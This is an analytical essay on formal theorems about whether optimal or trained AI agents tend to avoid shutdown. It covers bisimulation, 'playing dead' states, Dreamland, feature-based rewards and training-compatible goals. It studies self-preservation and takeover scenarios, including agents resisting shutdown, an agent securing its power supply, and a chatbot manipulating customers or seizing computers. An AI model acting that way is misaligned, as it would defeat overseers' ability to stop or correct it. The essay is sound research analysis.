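There are practical reasons to put a record of the past into the state. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) considers an agent that keeps learning after deployment. An ordinary environment model doesn't allow the agent's policy to change over time, but the model can include the agent's memory in the state. This splits each original state into one state for each possible content of the memory. For n adjustable 16-bit values, Gunter and colleagues give the number as 16ⁿ, but it should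 be 65,536ⁿ, because each value has 65,536 possible settings. They expect the agent never to reach the vast majority of these states. The memory stops changing when the machine is off, so it resembles the log that ends at shutdown. If goals assigned independent rewards to memory contents, almost all of them would favour staying on, but if goals ignore memory, adding it makes no difference.

### Merging states without losing anything

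Researchers call the merging of states "state abstraction". They usually do it to make a large problem small enough to solve, so they need to know which merges leave the answer unchanged.

Bisimulation is a strict test of whether two states can be treated as one. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The definition is recursive, since whether two states are bisimilar depends on which of the states that follow them are bisimilar. Gunter and colleagues credit Givan, Dean and Greig with using bisimulation in 2003 to shrink environment models. They prove that merging bisimilar states doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown among policies within a given distance of optimal.

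On the eight-state map, Thorstad's example goal gives L1 and L2 each a reward of 2, and no move from either state leaves the pair. They can therefore merge into one state, "in the left room", and R1 and R2 can merge into "in the right room" for the same reason. An agent with this goal loses no reward from the merging, because it gets 2 per step in the left room however it moves.

The merged map has six states. If we assign uniform rewards to them, a patient agent has three places to stay, and going left, going right and shutting down are each best for a third of goals, compared with about 29%, 47% and 24% on the original map. A goal that rewards only Off allows further merging, because all six states in the two rooms have reward 0 and never lead outside the rooms. The map then has three states (Start, Off and "in a room"), and shutting down is best for half of all goals.

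Each merge is exact for the goal it was made for, but it changes the result for goals in general. A measure such as POWER averages over all possible goals, meaning all the ways of assigning rewards to states, and most goals assign different rewards to any given pair of states. When every state has an independent reward, no two states are bisimilar for every goal, so no merge is exact for all goals. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) makes the same point about machine learning, that a compressed description of the world that suits one reward may discard features that another reward needs.

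### Detail the agent can't control

Merging states can still be safe for a large class of goals at once. Bastankhah and colleagues divide a state's features into those the agent can control, those it can't control but which affect the ones it can, and the rest. For a robot in a house, its own position is controllable. A door on a timer is outside its control but determines where it can go, while the static on a television screen is outside its control and affects nothing else.

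If goals depend only on the robot's position and the door, states that differ only in the static can be merged. Their rewards match by assumption. Their probabilities for the next position and door setting also match, because neither depends on the static, and the probabilities of all possible next static patterns add up to 1 whatever the current pattern is. The merge is therefore exact for every goal in the class. Ignoring the door as well would not be exact, because the robot's possible futures depend on whether the door is open.

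Bastankhah and colleagues then prove a related result about empowerment, which in deterministic worlds is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. In their more general version, empowerment is the most that an observer could learn about which policy the agent followed by looking at a later state. The future static carries no information about the policy, since the agent can't affect it. Reacting to the static doesn't increase empowerment, because for any policy that reacts to it, they construct one that ignores it and lets the observer learn at least as much. So at least one way of maximising empowerment ignores uncontrollable, irrelevant detail.

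They tested this in simulations of a maze, a four-legged walker and a kitchen seen as pixels, adding random noise that affected nothing else. The representations their agents learned varied at least about a thousand times more with the real features than with the noise. But in the maze, a learning method based on bisimulation picked up some of the noise when it was correlated over time. Exact bisimulation would ignore this noise, but the method relied on a learned prediction of the next state, and correlated noise is partly predictable.

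Empowerment treats the split shutdown state differently from POWER. If the agent can choose among k versions, shutting down leaves it log₂(k) bits of empowerment, which is one bit for two versions and two bits for four. If chance picks the version, the agent has zero bits, however many versions there are.

POWER, by contrast, changes when the state includes irrelevant noise. In the right-hand room of the eight-state map, the agent can move to R1 or R2 at every step, and its POWER is 2/3. Suppose the environment also flips a coin at every step, and each combination of place and coin face has its own uniformly random reward. The agent then chooses between two averages of two rewards each, and the better average has an expected value of 37/60, or about 0.617. Off still has POWER 1/2, so the gap between staying on and shutting down narrows from 0.167 to 0.117. Noise with more possible values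 would shrink the gap towards zero. Empowerment is one bit in the room and zero at Off, with or without the coin.

That gap can narrow without reducing the number of goals that favour survival. At the three-way fork, adding the same noise to every outcome left shutdown best for exactly 1/3 of goals. The noise makes the outcomes more similar in value, so the agent has less to gain from its choice, but most goals still favour the same option.

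An action log differs from static because the agent controls its contents. Ten presses, each a choice between two buttons, produce ten bits of empowerment even if they only leave a record. Empowerment therefore distinguishes the agent's choices from random events, but it can't discount choices that nobody would care about, because its definition doesn't include goals.

### States that are nearly alike

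Exact bisimulation is rare outside toy examples, because even a tiny difference in reward or transition probability breaks it. Gunter and colleagues use a graded version, first developed by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup in 2004, which assigns a distance to any two states:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions of [c_R × difference in reward + c_T × distance between the next states]

The weights c_R and c_T sum to 1. When the next state is uncertain, the last term measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one state's distribution over next states into the other's. Bisimilar states have distance 0. Two states that the agent can never leave, with rewards that differ by 0.01, are 0.01 apart whatever the weights.

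The same idea gives a distance between whole models, which is small if every state in each model has a close counterpart in the other. The states need not match one to one, so splitting one state into two that behave almost identically produces a model close to the original. Under the counts in the first table, however, the split model would have an extra outcome.

They also ask a different question from Turner and colleagues, since they assume that the goal is known and that agents pursuing it already shut down, perhaps because the agents discount the future heavily. Suppose that in a given model, every policy within ε of the best value reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, from any starting state. By Theorem 5.7, there is some distance δ such that, in any model closer than δ, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps. The theorem also requires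 that no other state lie within √δ of the new model's shutdown states.

The proof starts by merging all bisimilar states in the original model, which doesn't affect the time to shutdown. If δ is small enough, each state in the new model has exactly one close counterpart among the merged states. The transition probabilities of a state and its counterpart then differ only slightly, so the average time to shutdown changes by less than one step.

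The isolation requirement rules out what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". They add a state that is almost indistinguishable from shutdown and redirect to it every transition that used to lead to shutdown. An agent in this state usually stays there, but one action gives it a small probability of escaping each time it is taken. The new model is very close to the original, but agents that used to shut down never do. With γ = 0.9, eight states and ε = 0.1, the construction requires an escape probability below 0.000125, so an agent repeating that action would take more than 8,000 steps on average to escape.

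Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour and compare it to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. The comparison is a little too strong, because they redirected every route to the real shutdown state, so no policy in the altered model can reach it. The example is closer to a faulty off switch. It still shows the danger of a coarse model. Someone who merged "off" with "looks off" would calculate nearly the right value for every policy but wrongly conclude that the machine stays off.

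The paper acknowledges that its theorem may cover little. The permitted change may be extremely small. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every action also makes any model formally safe, but when N is large this changes the model very little and gives no practical protection. An agent that eventually shuts down may have resisted shutdown first.

Their other theorem drops goals altogether and applies to a fixed policy, such as a large language model. A state consists of the model's internal numerical representation of its input (an embedding), together with facts about the world that the model can't see, and an action is the next piece of text it emits. Safety is the probability that this policy eventually reaches shutdown. If the inputs or the environment change slightly, that probability can fall by at most the size of the change multiplied by

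1/(1−λ) × [1 + 1/(1−λ)] × number of shutdown states,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is higher the longer the agent tends to take to shut down. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9 the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 11 percentage points. With λ = 0.99 it is 10,100, and a change of 0.0001 is already enough to make the guarantee empty. The bound applies only to sufficiently small changes in any case.

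In this setting the language model does some of the splitting. Gunter and colleagues hope to keep test inputs and real inputs so similar that their embeddings nearly coincide, but a more capable model is better at distinguishing the two, and its embeddings of them move further apart. They note that developers could at least detect this separation by measuring it directly.

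## Who decides which states the model contains?

If an analyst could split an agent's shutdown state at will, they could get almost any result from the theorems. Turner used to accept that the results depended on subjective choices of this kind, but he changed his mind. In the forum post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he argues that the analyst has nothing left to choose, because the people who build the agent decide what it can observe and do, and the task determines what happens next.

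### Five googolplex ghosts

Turner's example is the full Pac-Man video game. When the player loses the last life, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration. For most goals, a patient agent does best to avoid the nearest ghost, because running into it leaves the agent stuck in one such state. But a sceptic could say that this state is actually "5 googolplex" different states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner agrees that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost, because death would offer by far the most choice.

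Turner then asks what would make the claim about the ghost true. Somebody has to write the code that turns the world into an input for the policy, such as a camera image or a game screen, and the code that turns the policy's output into a movement, for example by sending a motor a number from 1 to 10. Turner calls these the state and action encodings. If the next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, the encodings and the rules of the game together define an environment model. So the claim means that the agent's input can take 5 googolplex different values for this one death, and that a designer could in theory give each value its own reward. This is testable, and Turner says it is false.

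A rough count supports him. A screen with 100,000 pixels and 256 colours can show at most 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, a number with about 241,000 digits. A googolplex has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, so no physical computer could store the label of one state in a model with a googolplex of them.

This still allows a million states, which need only 20 bits, or 20 spare black-or-white pixels on the game-over screen. But, as with the split shutdown state, those pixels would make death attractive under most goals only if the agent could choose their pattern. The game-over screen in Turner's example has many versions because it shows the final configuration. The agent gets only one version by dying at once and has to stay alive to reach the others, so this kind of detail strengthens the case for survival.

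Under Turner's rule, the analyst still has to decide where the environment ends. Turner leaves out hardware failures and stray gamma rays because he doesn't think they are worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. That is sensible for Pac-Man, but if an agent could interfere with the computer it runs on, a model without the computer couldn't represent that interference, which is the behaviour in dispute.

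The condition on the next input can also fail. A still picture of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving, so two situations with different futures can look identical. A designer can fix this by using the whole history of inputs and actions as the state. A contributor to the forum discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* notes that any environment can be treated as a model with infinitely many states, and that an algorithm could learn a rule for mapping histories to a finite set of states. But there may be no finite set that preserves the environment's exact behaviour. Somebody then has to choose an approximation, because the environment alone doesn't determine which one to use.

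### Is the encoding itself a choice?

A commenter named Adam agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. Adam wrote that once someone has chosen the interface, the real world mostly fixes the model, but that this only moves the subjectivity into the choice of interface. He proposed a model of Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. In this model, going right no longer seeks more POWER than going left, because each direction leads to one final state and each final state is best for half of all goals.

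Adam thought that models trade simplicity against accuracy. A model should have few states and actions so that it is usable, but enough to capture the subtle cases that matter for good play. By this standard, his own three-state version is too simple, and ofer's log of every past action is too complex. He doubted that one true encoding exists, but expected the acceptable ones to be similar enough that the conclusion about power wouldn't change.

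But whether an agent plays well depends on its goal. Adam's three-state version doesn't hurt the play of an agent that earns points only for staying alive, but it fails for an agent that wants cherries. So we can't use the trade-off to choose an encoding until we specify which goals the agent might have.

Turner replied that the interface depends on the agent's architecture, which is an empirical matter. He didn't claim that only one architecture is possible. To predict what future agents will do, he would start from the real environment, consider the encodings that engineers might supply, fix a distribution of goals for each encoding, and see what the theory predicts. The three-ending Pac-Man from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose an analyst gives these probabilities to three encodings, with a patient agent and independent rewards:

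| What the agent's input distinguishes | Goals favouring survival | Analyst's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost, apple, cherry | 2/3 | 60% |
| Dead, alive | 1/2 | 30% |
| Four deaths the agent can choose between, apple, cherry | 1/3 | 10% |

The weighted average for survival is about 58%. An analyst who swapped the 60% and the 10% would get about 42% and predict that most goals favour death.

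Turner says that such a prediction has no subjective degrees of freedom once we account for our beliefs about architectures and goals. The two analysts differ in exactly those beliefs. They disagree about what engineers will build, and events could prove one of them wrong. Adam and Turner are both right, because they use "subjective" differently. Adam calls the encoding subjective because a designer could reasonably have chosen another. Turner would call it subjective only if an analyst could change it without changing anything in the world.

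Adam also worried that testing a claim about the encoding could be catastrophic if it meant running optimal agents to see what they do. Turner answered that one only needs to know the encodings and the environment's dynamics. He is right, because the number of values an input can take is a property of the software. He also thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little practical difference, though he didn't claim it. In the small example above, the result is one third under one encoding and two thirds under another.

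### The chatbot that keeps talking

ofer tried the rule on a chatbot that a company trains by trial and error to work as a salesperson. Each training episode is a single exchange with one customer, and the state is all the text that the two have written so far. Does that text include messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window? If so, the chatbot can always write another message, and every message leads to a new text. The model is then an unrolled tree like the logged machine, and POWER is the same in every state when rewards are independent.

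Turner agreed and saw no problem with it. No kind of message helps achieve most goals defined over texts, so optimal policies have no common tendency.

Including the browser window in the model makes a large difference. Suppose the chatbot writes three messages, chooses between two each time, and always gets the same reply to the same text. Eight finished conversations are possible, four after each opening message, so each opening is best for half of all goals. Now suppose that a rude opening makes the customer leave. The rude opening then leads to one finished conversation and the polite one to four, so the polite opening, which keeps the customer talking, is best for 80% of goals.

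Constant POWER also requires customers to be equally predictable after every message. Suppose that after one opening, the chatbot picks one of two closing messages and knows exactly how the customer will respond to each. After the other opening, it has the same choice, but the customer responds to each message in one of two ways at random. With uniform rewards on the finished conversations, the chatbot's best choice earns an average of 2/3 with the predictable customer and about 0.617 with the random one, the same values as the right-hand room without and with the coin. For about 59% of goals, the opening that leads to the predictable customer is better. So a chatbot can gain from having a customer who is easy to steer, even in a model that contains only text.

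ofer had something more dramatic in mind. A sufficiently capable chatbot might hack or manipulate the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies in the text model have no such tendency. He accused ofer of secretly switching from a model of the text to a model of the physical world. The text model has no resources in it, and if someone added them, the POWER of its states would change accordingly.

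ofer then explained that he did mean the physical world. His state lists the position of every atom in an Earth-like environment. To avoid the problem of embedded agency, which is how to model an agent that is part of the world it acts on, he left the chatbot's computer out. The chatbot's words simply appear in the world at each step, as if by magic. The goal is the money the client pays, and the best plan might involve taking over most of the world's computers.

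Turner still saw no instrumental convergence. Nothing in such a world can stop the words from appearing, and ofer assumed that each sequence of words leads to a different arrangement of atoms. The map is therefore the same as for an agent writing strings on a blank page. If most goals favoured conquest in the world of atoms, most goals would also favour certain strings on the blank page, a conclusion Turner called absurd.

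His argument is valid for the goals he was counting, which are all possible ways of assigning rewards to arrangements of atoms. ofer, however, had a single goal in mind, the client's payments, and by instrumental convergence he meant Bostrom's looser claim about a wide range of goals. He said he would care about "most reward functions" only if someone had picked an AI's goal at random from all possible goals, and, as with the log, he wanted to give simple goals more weight.

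The same state graph can support different conclusions, depending on which outcomes the goals distinguish. Suppose the chatbot's first message either takes over the payment system or makes an ordinary sales pitch, and each leads to four possible arrangements of atoms. If every arrangement has an independent reward, each message is best for half of all goals. Now suppose that goals depend only on the amount the client pays. After the takeover the chatbot can bring about payments of 0, 50, 100 or 1,000, and after the pitch only 0 or 50. If each amount is equally likely to be the one a goal rewards most, the takeover is strictly better for half of these goals, and the two messages tie for the rest.

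Turner replied that anyone who wants to favor simple goals can give them more weight when calculating POWER. That settles the mathematics but not which weighting describes real systems. ofer added a note accepting some blame for the confusion because he had first described the state as text. Neither model fits a chatbot that a company runs, because the chatbot's words reach real people and someone can switch off its computer. Turner's method starts from the real environment, so a model built with it would have to include both facts.

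### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state in Dreamland represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Most goals favour entering Dreamland if it is large enough to contain a copy of the futures in both rooms of the eight-state map.

It doesn't have to be very large. If the agent can also stay where it is, three states are enough, with one copying the room's entrance and two copying the states beyond it. For a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour Dreamland over both rooms grows quickly:

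| States in Dreamland | Goals favouring Dreamland |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

With three states, 49% is still the largest share, since about 32% of goals favour the right-hand room and 19% the left.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easily remedied by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but argues that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive, because a single shutdown state and a huge network would then produce much the same behaviour.

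The remedy is harder than it sounds. Under Turner's rule, Dreamland has to exist in the software, with inputs that distinguish its states and actions that move between them. Engineers could build that, but teaching an agent that Dreamland exists doesn't make it want anything there. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't get any in a dream state, so a hundred dream states are worth no more to it than one. To make Dreamland attractive, developers would have to give the agent goals that favour particular dream states. If they could shape goals that precisely, they could presumably also make it willing to shut down.

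A real Dreamland would also run on a computer that someone could unplug. If the chance of this were 1% at each step, Dreamland would last 100 steps on average. A patient agent that loved counting sheep would then have a reason to secure the power supply before entering. Thorstad's network is safe partly because he stipulates that nothing outside can affect it. Turner and colleagues can therefore accept his result about the model without agreeing that it removes the threat.

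The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape. Turner could reply that the encoding determines which states to count, but this works only if the encoding merges the dream states. If the agent receives the same input whichever sheep it is counting, Dreamland is one state and the original count stands. If the inputs differ and the agent still values the dream states equally, the reason must lie in its goals, which the encoding doesn't specify. The same goes for the states of a running machine, whose variety matters only if the agent's goals distinguish between them.

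In his earlier paper, Thorstad made the stronger claim that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we can no longer use most of the theorems' results. That seems too strong, because someone can still count the things the coffee robot could bring about while running, even though it has no use for either Off or Dreamland. But whoever does the counting needs a reason for choosing what to count, and the theorems don't provide one.

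### The concepts an agent plans with

Turner later came to think he had applied the theorems to the wrong object. In an older forum exchange, the commenter ricraz had told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. As an example, ricraz said the best arrangement of neurons for human reproductive success would probably let people be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, which tells us nothing about how people behave. ricraz also argued that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function that trained it, and that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes.

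Turner disagreed at the time. He compared his work to studying a spherical cow before a real one, and argued that if an agent would get more reward under most goals by continuing to run, a clever agent can recognize this even if it isn't optimal. He later added a note conceding that ricraz had been "very right" and that failing to listen had been a serious error. He still considered the theorems interesting, but as results about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology" (the set of concepts an agent uses to represent situations when it plans), not about optimal policies for a reward function.

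This changes his answer about who decides which states the model contains. In the discussion about subjectivity, he had told a commenter that the model is complete once we give the agent sensors and actions, and that he didn't mean the agent's own picture of the world. The later note applies the theorems to that picture. An agent that receives every pixel of the Pac-Man screen might plan only in terms of "alive" and "dead". Adam's three-state version would then describe the agent's planning correctly, even though the agent's designers encoded far more detail. Training produces those concepts, and the designers may not know what they are.

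How many kinds of death an agent's concepts include is still a question of fact. The number is not 5 googolplex, but it is much harder to find out whether it is one or six. A researcher couldn't tell from the input specification alone, and would have to study the network's internal workings or infer its concepts from its behaviour.

The theorems compare each goal with its permuted versions, so they also require that training can produce those versions. Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that highly capable trained agents may pursue internal goals over their own model of the environment, and that different reward settings would instil different goals. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument. For the three-ending game, someone would have to show that training can turn an agent that wants cherries into one that wants the ghost, and that this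 holds for the agent's own concepts of cherries and the ghost. If training never produced agents that want the ghost, survival would be more common than the theorems predict. In a model where training favours shutdown, the same limitation would make survival less common than predicted.

### An agent whose input is a growing text

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The language model receives a text and adds to it, the surrounding program appends whatever the tool returns, and the language model receives the longer text. If the state is the whole text so far, Turner's condition on the next input holds automatically, because the state contains everything the agent has received and done. The text only grows, so no state recurs, and this choice of states gives an unrolled model without anyone adding a log.

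If a model writes with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and can stop at any point up to a fixed length, the texts of full length outnumber all the shorter ones together by almost 50,000 to 1. If every finished text has its own independent reward, about 99.998% of goals favour writing until the limit. But language models routinely end their answers long before the limit, so training doesn't give them anything like a random goal over finished texts.

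Such an agent can also enter a kind of Dreamland at any time by filling the rest of its text with numbered sheep. "Forty sheep" and "forty-one sheep" are different texts, so the encoding doesn't merge them. We therefore can't give the reply that works for Pac-Man, where the screen shows a single game-over state after a death. We can learn whether the agent treats all sheep-counting as equally pointless only from its goals or concepts.

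Real agents also have a context window, which limits how much text they can receive at once. When the history outgrows it, the surrounding program may drop or summarise the oldest part. Two different histories can then produce the same input, which merges them into one state. A file the agent created earlier may still exist after every mention of it has gone from the text, so what the agent reads next can depend on something its input no longer contains. The rule for summarising is part of the state encoding, and a programmer may well choose it by weighing cost against performance, much as Adam described.

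Rewards can also depend on facts outside the text. Another commenter on Turner's post objected that in practice the reward will usually be decoupled from the agent's sensors, and that this would severely limit a general theory. Turner asked for a concrete example, and the two didn't resolve the point. A coding agent could be an example if its developer rewards it when the finished program passes hidden tests. The same text could then earn a reward in one case and nothing in another, for instance because a file the agent never opened was different, so the reward is not a function of the text.

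One can make reward a function of the text again by giving each text its expected reward, averaged over whatever the text leaves unknown. But this gives nearly the same value to a huge number of texts that describe equally good programs in different words. Such a goal is very different from one that rewards each text independently, so the 99.998% figure does not apply to it.

Turner's original rule is easy to apply to this agent, because anyone can check that its builders chose text as the input. His later view focuses on the concepts the agent uses to plan, which might be files, tests and permissions. If those concepts include being able to run commands and no longer being able to, the agent can represent the difference between staying on and shutting down. We can't tell from the input format whether the agent, when planning, treats the many things it could do with those commands as thousands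 of outcomes or as one.

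## Does the result depend on what the agent's goals can distinguish?

Extra states matter only if the agent's goals assign them different values, and in practice people reward agents for particular properties of a situation. Pac-Man is rewarded for eating dots, a football program for reaching the end zone, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Turner calls these properties features, and he worked out what happens to the theorems when rewards can depend only on features.

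### Shapes on a grid

Turner's example is a grid with six squares. From Start, the agent can go left to a blank square and on to a triangle, or go right to another blank square and on to a circle or a star. It can stop in any square, so it has two places to stop on the left and three on the right.

If each square has its own reward, the theorems give a fairly weak result. The right side contains a copy of the left side plus one extra square. So in every orbit (all the goals made by swapping one goal's rewards between states), going right is at least as good as going left for at least half of the goals. If the rewards are independent, that share is 3/5 by the counting rule.

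Now suppose rewards depend only on shape. A goal is then a set of three weights, one for each shape, and a blank square is worth nothing. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, going left is best only when the triangle has the 3, which happens in two of the six ways to assign the weights. In every orbit, going right is at least as good as going left for at least 2/3 of the goals. The share is higher in some orbits, such as when all three shapes have the same weight and going left is never strictly better. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, which it can reach on either side.

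The result is stronger because the blank squares no longer count as separate outcomes. This leaves one shape on the left and two on the right.

### Alive, dead, or holding ore

Features can also remove the tendency. Suppose an agent has one final state if it dies and 1,000 if it survives. With a separate reward for each state, goals that favour survival outnumber goals that favour death by 1,000 to 1. But suppose the only feature is whether the agent survived or died, so that goals can't distinguish between the 1,000 survival states. A goal then has two weights, and swapping them turns any goal that favours survival into one that favours death. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, even though the agent has the same options as before.

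Most goals fall between these extremes. If a robot's goals give separate weights to being off and to being in each of nine rooms, then under the counting rule staying on is best for 90% of those goals, however many positions each room has.

This assumes that "off" has its own weight. Often a machine that is off just lacks whatever the goal is about, and then the signs of the weights matter more than their order. Turner considers an agent that learns to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. Its reward at the end of each game is a weighted sum of the resources it holds. If any weight is positive, a good enough training process teaches it to gather that resource, and so to avoid an early defeat. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid defeat. If all the weights are zero, the agent plays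 as badly after training as it did before.

Reordering the weights can't make a negative weight positive, so counting permutations doesn't help here. We need to know which weights a designer would plausibly choose, and most designers would presumably want the agent to collect something.

Even negative weights don't guarantee a harmless agent. A commenter pointed out that an agent with a large stock to get rid of might want to cripple its opponent first to prevent interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but in the ordinary version of StarCraft II, players start with so little that an agent can spend it all on a unit or two.

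### When a symmetry carries over to features

The theorems rely on symmetries between states, but a symmetry between states doesn't always produce one between features. According to Turner, it does if swapping the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the feature labels, meaning that the two operations commute.

The grid of shapes meets this condition. If we swap the triangle's square with the circle's square and then look at the shape, we get a circle. We also get a circle if we look at the triangle first and then exchange the labels "triangle" and "circle". The blank squares stay blank either way.

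Rewards computed from coordinates can fail the condition. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0), and the reward for each square is a times its x-coordinate plus b times its y-coordinate. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sides have the same structure, so if each square had its own reward, as many goals would favor going left as going right.

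If we swap (−1, 0) with its mirror image and then read the coordinates, we get (1, 0). If we read the coordinates first and then exchange x and y, we get (0, −1), which is on neither side, because exchanging labels can't remove a minus sign.

With a = b = 1, the best square on the right is worth 2 and the best on the left is worth −1. With a = b = −1, these values are swapped. Exchanging two equal weights does nothing, so each of these goals is alone in its orbit. The agent goes right under the first goal and left under the second, so neither direction has a majority in every orbit. A designer who uses only positive weights will always get an agent that goes right.

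Coordinates don't always cause this problem. Suppose the agent can either go up to (0, 1) or go right, where the squares it can reach include (1, 0). Exchanging a and b turns every goal that strictly favours going up into one that favours going right, so the usual argument works.

### Actions, observations and states

Goals can also distinguish between ways of reaching the same situation. In another of Turner's examples, an agent watches a screen with four black-or-white pixels and picks one to flip at each of 50 steps. If it picks the first pixel on the first step, it "dies", and the picture stays frozen whatever it picks later. Otherwise, it can keep flipping pixels until the end.

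After the first step, the agent has 4⁴⁹ sequences of choices, or about 3 × 10²⁹. The table compares dying with flipping the second pixel first, assuming each outcome a goal can distinguish has an independent value.

| What goals can distinguish | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Goals favouring survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action and every picture | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 50% |
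| The sequence of pictures | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The final picture, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 89% |

Turner describes the tendency to survive as nonexistent in the first case, strong in the second and moderate in the third. For the last row, he counts 16 final pictures, which would give 94%. But each step flips exactly one pixel, so after 50 steps an even number of pixels must differ from the starting picture, which leaves only eight possible pictures.

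The first row resembles the log that kept recording button presses after shutdown. Any goal that favours survival can be paired with one that favours death by swapping the values of histories where the agent survives and histories where it dies.

If goals can't depend on actions, all of the dead agent's 4⁴⁹ sequences of choices must get the same value, because they produce the same frozen picture. The exchange that balanced the two sides would give them different values, which is no longer allowed. Goals can still distinguish the living agent's sequences, because every flip shows on the screen. Dropping actions from the record therefore brings the tendency back.

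Goals that depend only on the final state ignore still more information, yet they make the tendency to stay alive weaker. A dead agent already has only one distinguishable outcome, so ignoring more information can only merge the outcomes of a living agent. The effect of making goals less detailed therefore depends on whether the change merges the dead agent's outcomes or the living agent's.

### Which swapped goals could an agent have?

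Turner thinks most permutations of a realistic goal are implausible, because they give one state a high reward and a similar state a low one without any simple rule behind the difference.

The theorem that Turner and Tadepalli proved in 2022 allows for a restricted set of goals. It requires that whenever a goal in the set favours the smaller side, its swapped partners are in the set too. Suppose that training Pac-Man could produce only these three goals:

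| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |

Two of the three goals favour death, although four of the six in the full orbit favour survival. The theorem doesn't apply because the set lacks some of the partners that goals favouring death need. Goals that favour survival don't need partners, so a set with no goals that favour death would meet the requirement automatically.

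Turner and Tadepalli illustrate a plausible swap with *Montezuma's Revenge*. A goal awards points for each key, sword, torch or amulet the agent holds at the end, with a different positive value for each type of item. The first room has a key, and a sword is a few rooms away. They argue that an agent that stays in the first room must value the key more than the sword, so exchanging the two values would send it after the sword. A designer could easily choose either set of values. But according to their list, the agent can also finish with both items, so an agent that maximised its points would leave the first room with or without the swap. The swap matters only for an agent that hasn't learned to collect both.

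One common proposal for weighting goals by plausibility is to halve a goal's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, suggested that the theorems would still hold under this weighting, because a swapped goal can be described by the original goal plus a short instruction for the swap. Another commenter objected that the instruction would also have to describe the environment, which would take far more than 100 bits even in a very simple case. Shah withdrew the claim.

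The objection is strong. If a goal has n partners, specifying one of them takes about log₂(n) bits, which divides that partner's weight by n. This cancels the advantage of having n partners, and describing the swap reduces their weight further. Some partners may have short descriptions of their own, but the general argument doesn't guarantee it.

Turner argued that favoring simple goals wouldn't change his conclusion about goals over full histories of actions. A goal that rewards taking a given action at a given step is about equally short to describe whichever action it names, so even simple goals of this kind have no common tendency.

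### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, and they consider only the goals for which its actions in training were the best available. They call these goals the training-compatible set.

One example is CoinRun, a game where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as goals. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

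Krakovna and Kramar reason that training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so a goal still fits the training if those rewards are swapped with one another. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or keep going, and where it can't return to any state it saw in training. Suppose there are n states that it can reach and revisit often enough. If shutting down is best, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of those n states makes shutting down no longer best. So at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. To turn this share into a probability, they assume that training picks one of these goals uniformly at random.

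"Often enough" means that the discounted number of visits must be greater than 1. If the agent arrives after d steps and then stays, that number is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, any state where the agent can stay meets this condition if it is within 22 steps, and with γ = 0.99, if it is within 459 steps. More states therefore count for a more patient agent, and a larger share of its possible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

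The threshold is so low because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model. On the eight-state map, an agent that entered Off received its reward at every later step. Under that rule, the same argument would work only for resting places one step away, unless the agent were fully patient.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every state had a reward of −1, shutting down would give a total discounted reward of −1, while staying on with γ = 0.9 would give −10. The agent should then shut down, and swapping equal rewards wouldn't change that.

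The argument also seems to need an unstated assumption. Suppose an action that the agent never took in some training state led to an unvisited state. Giving that unvisited state a high reward could make the untried action the best one, and the goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour. So the unvisited states involved in the swaps must also be unreachable from the training states. Separate game levels would satisfy this condition, but a shutdown button that was always available during training and never pressed would not.

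The papers acknowledge most of their simplifications and call for work to relax them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result idealises compatibility with training instead of optimality, and it is still an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.
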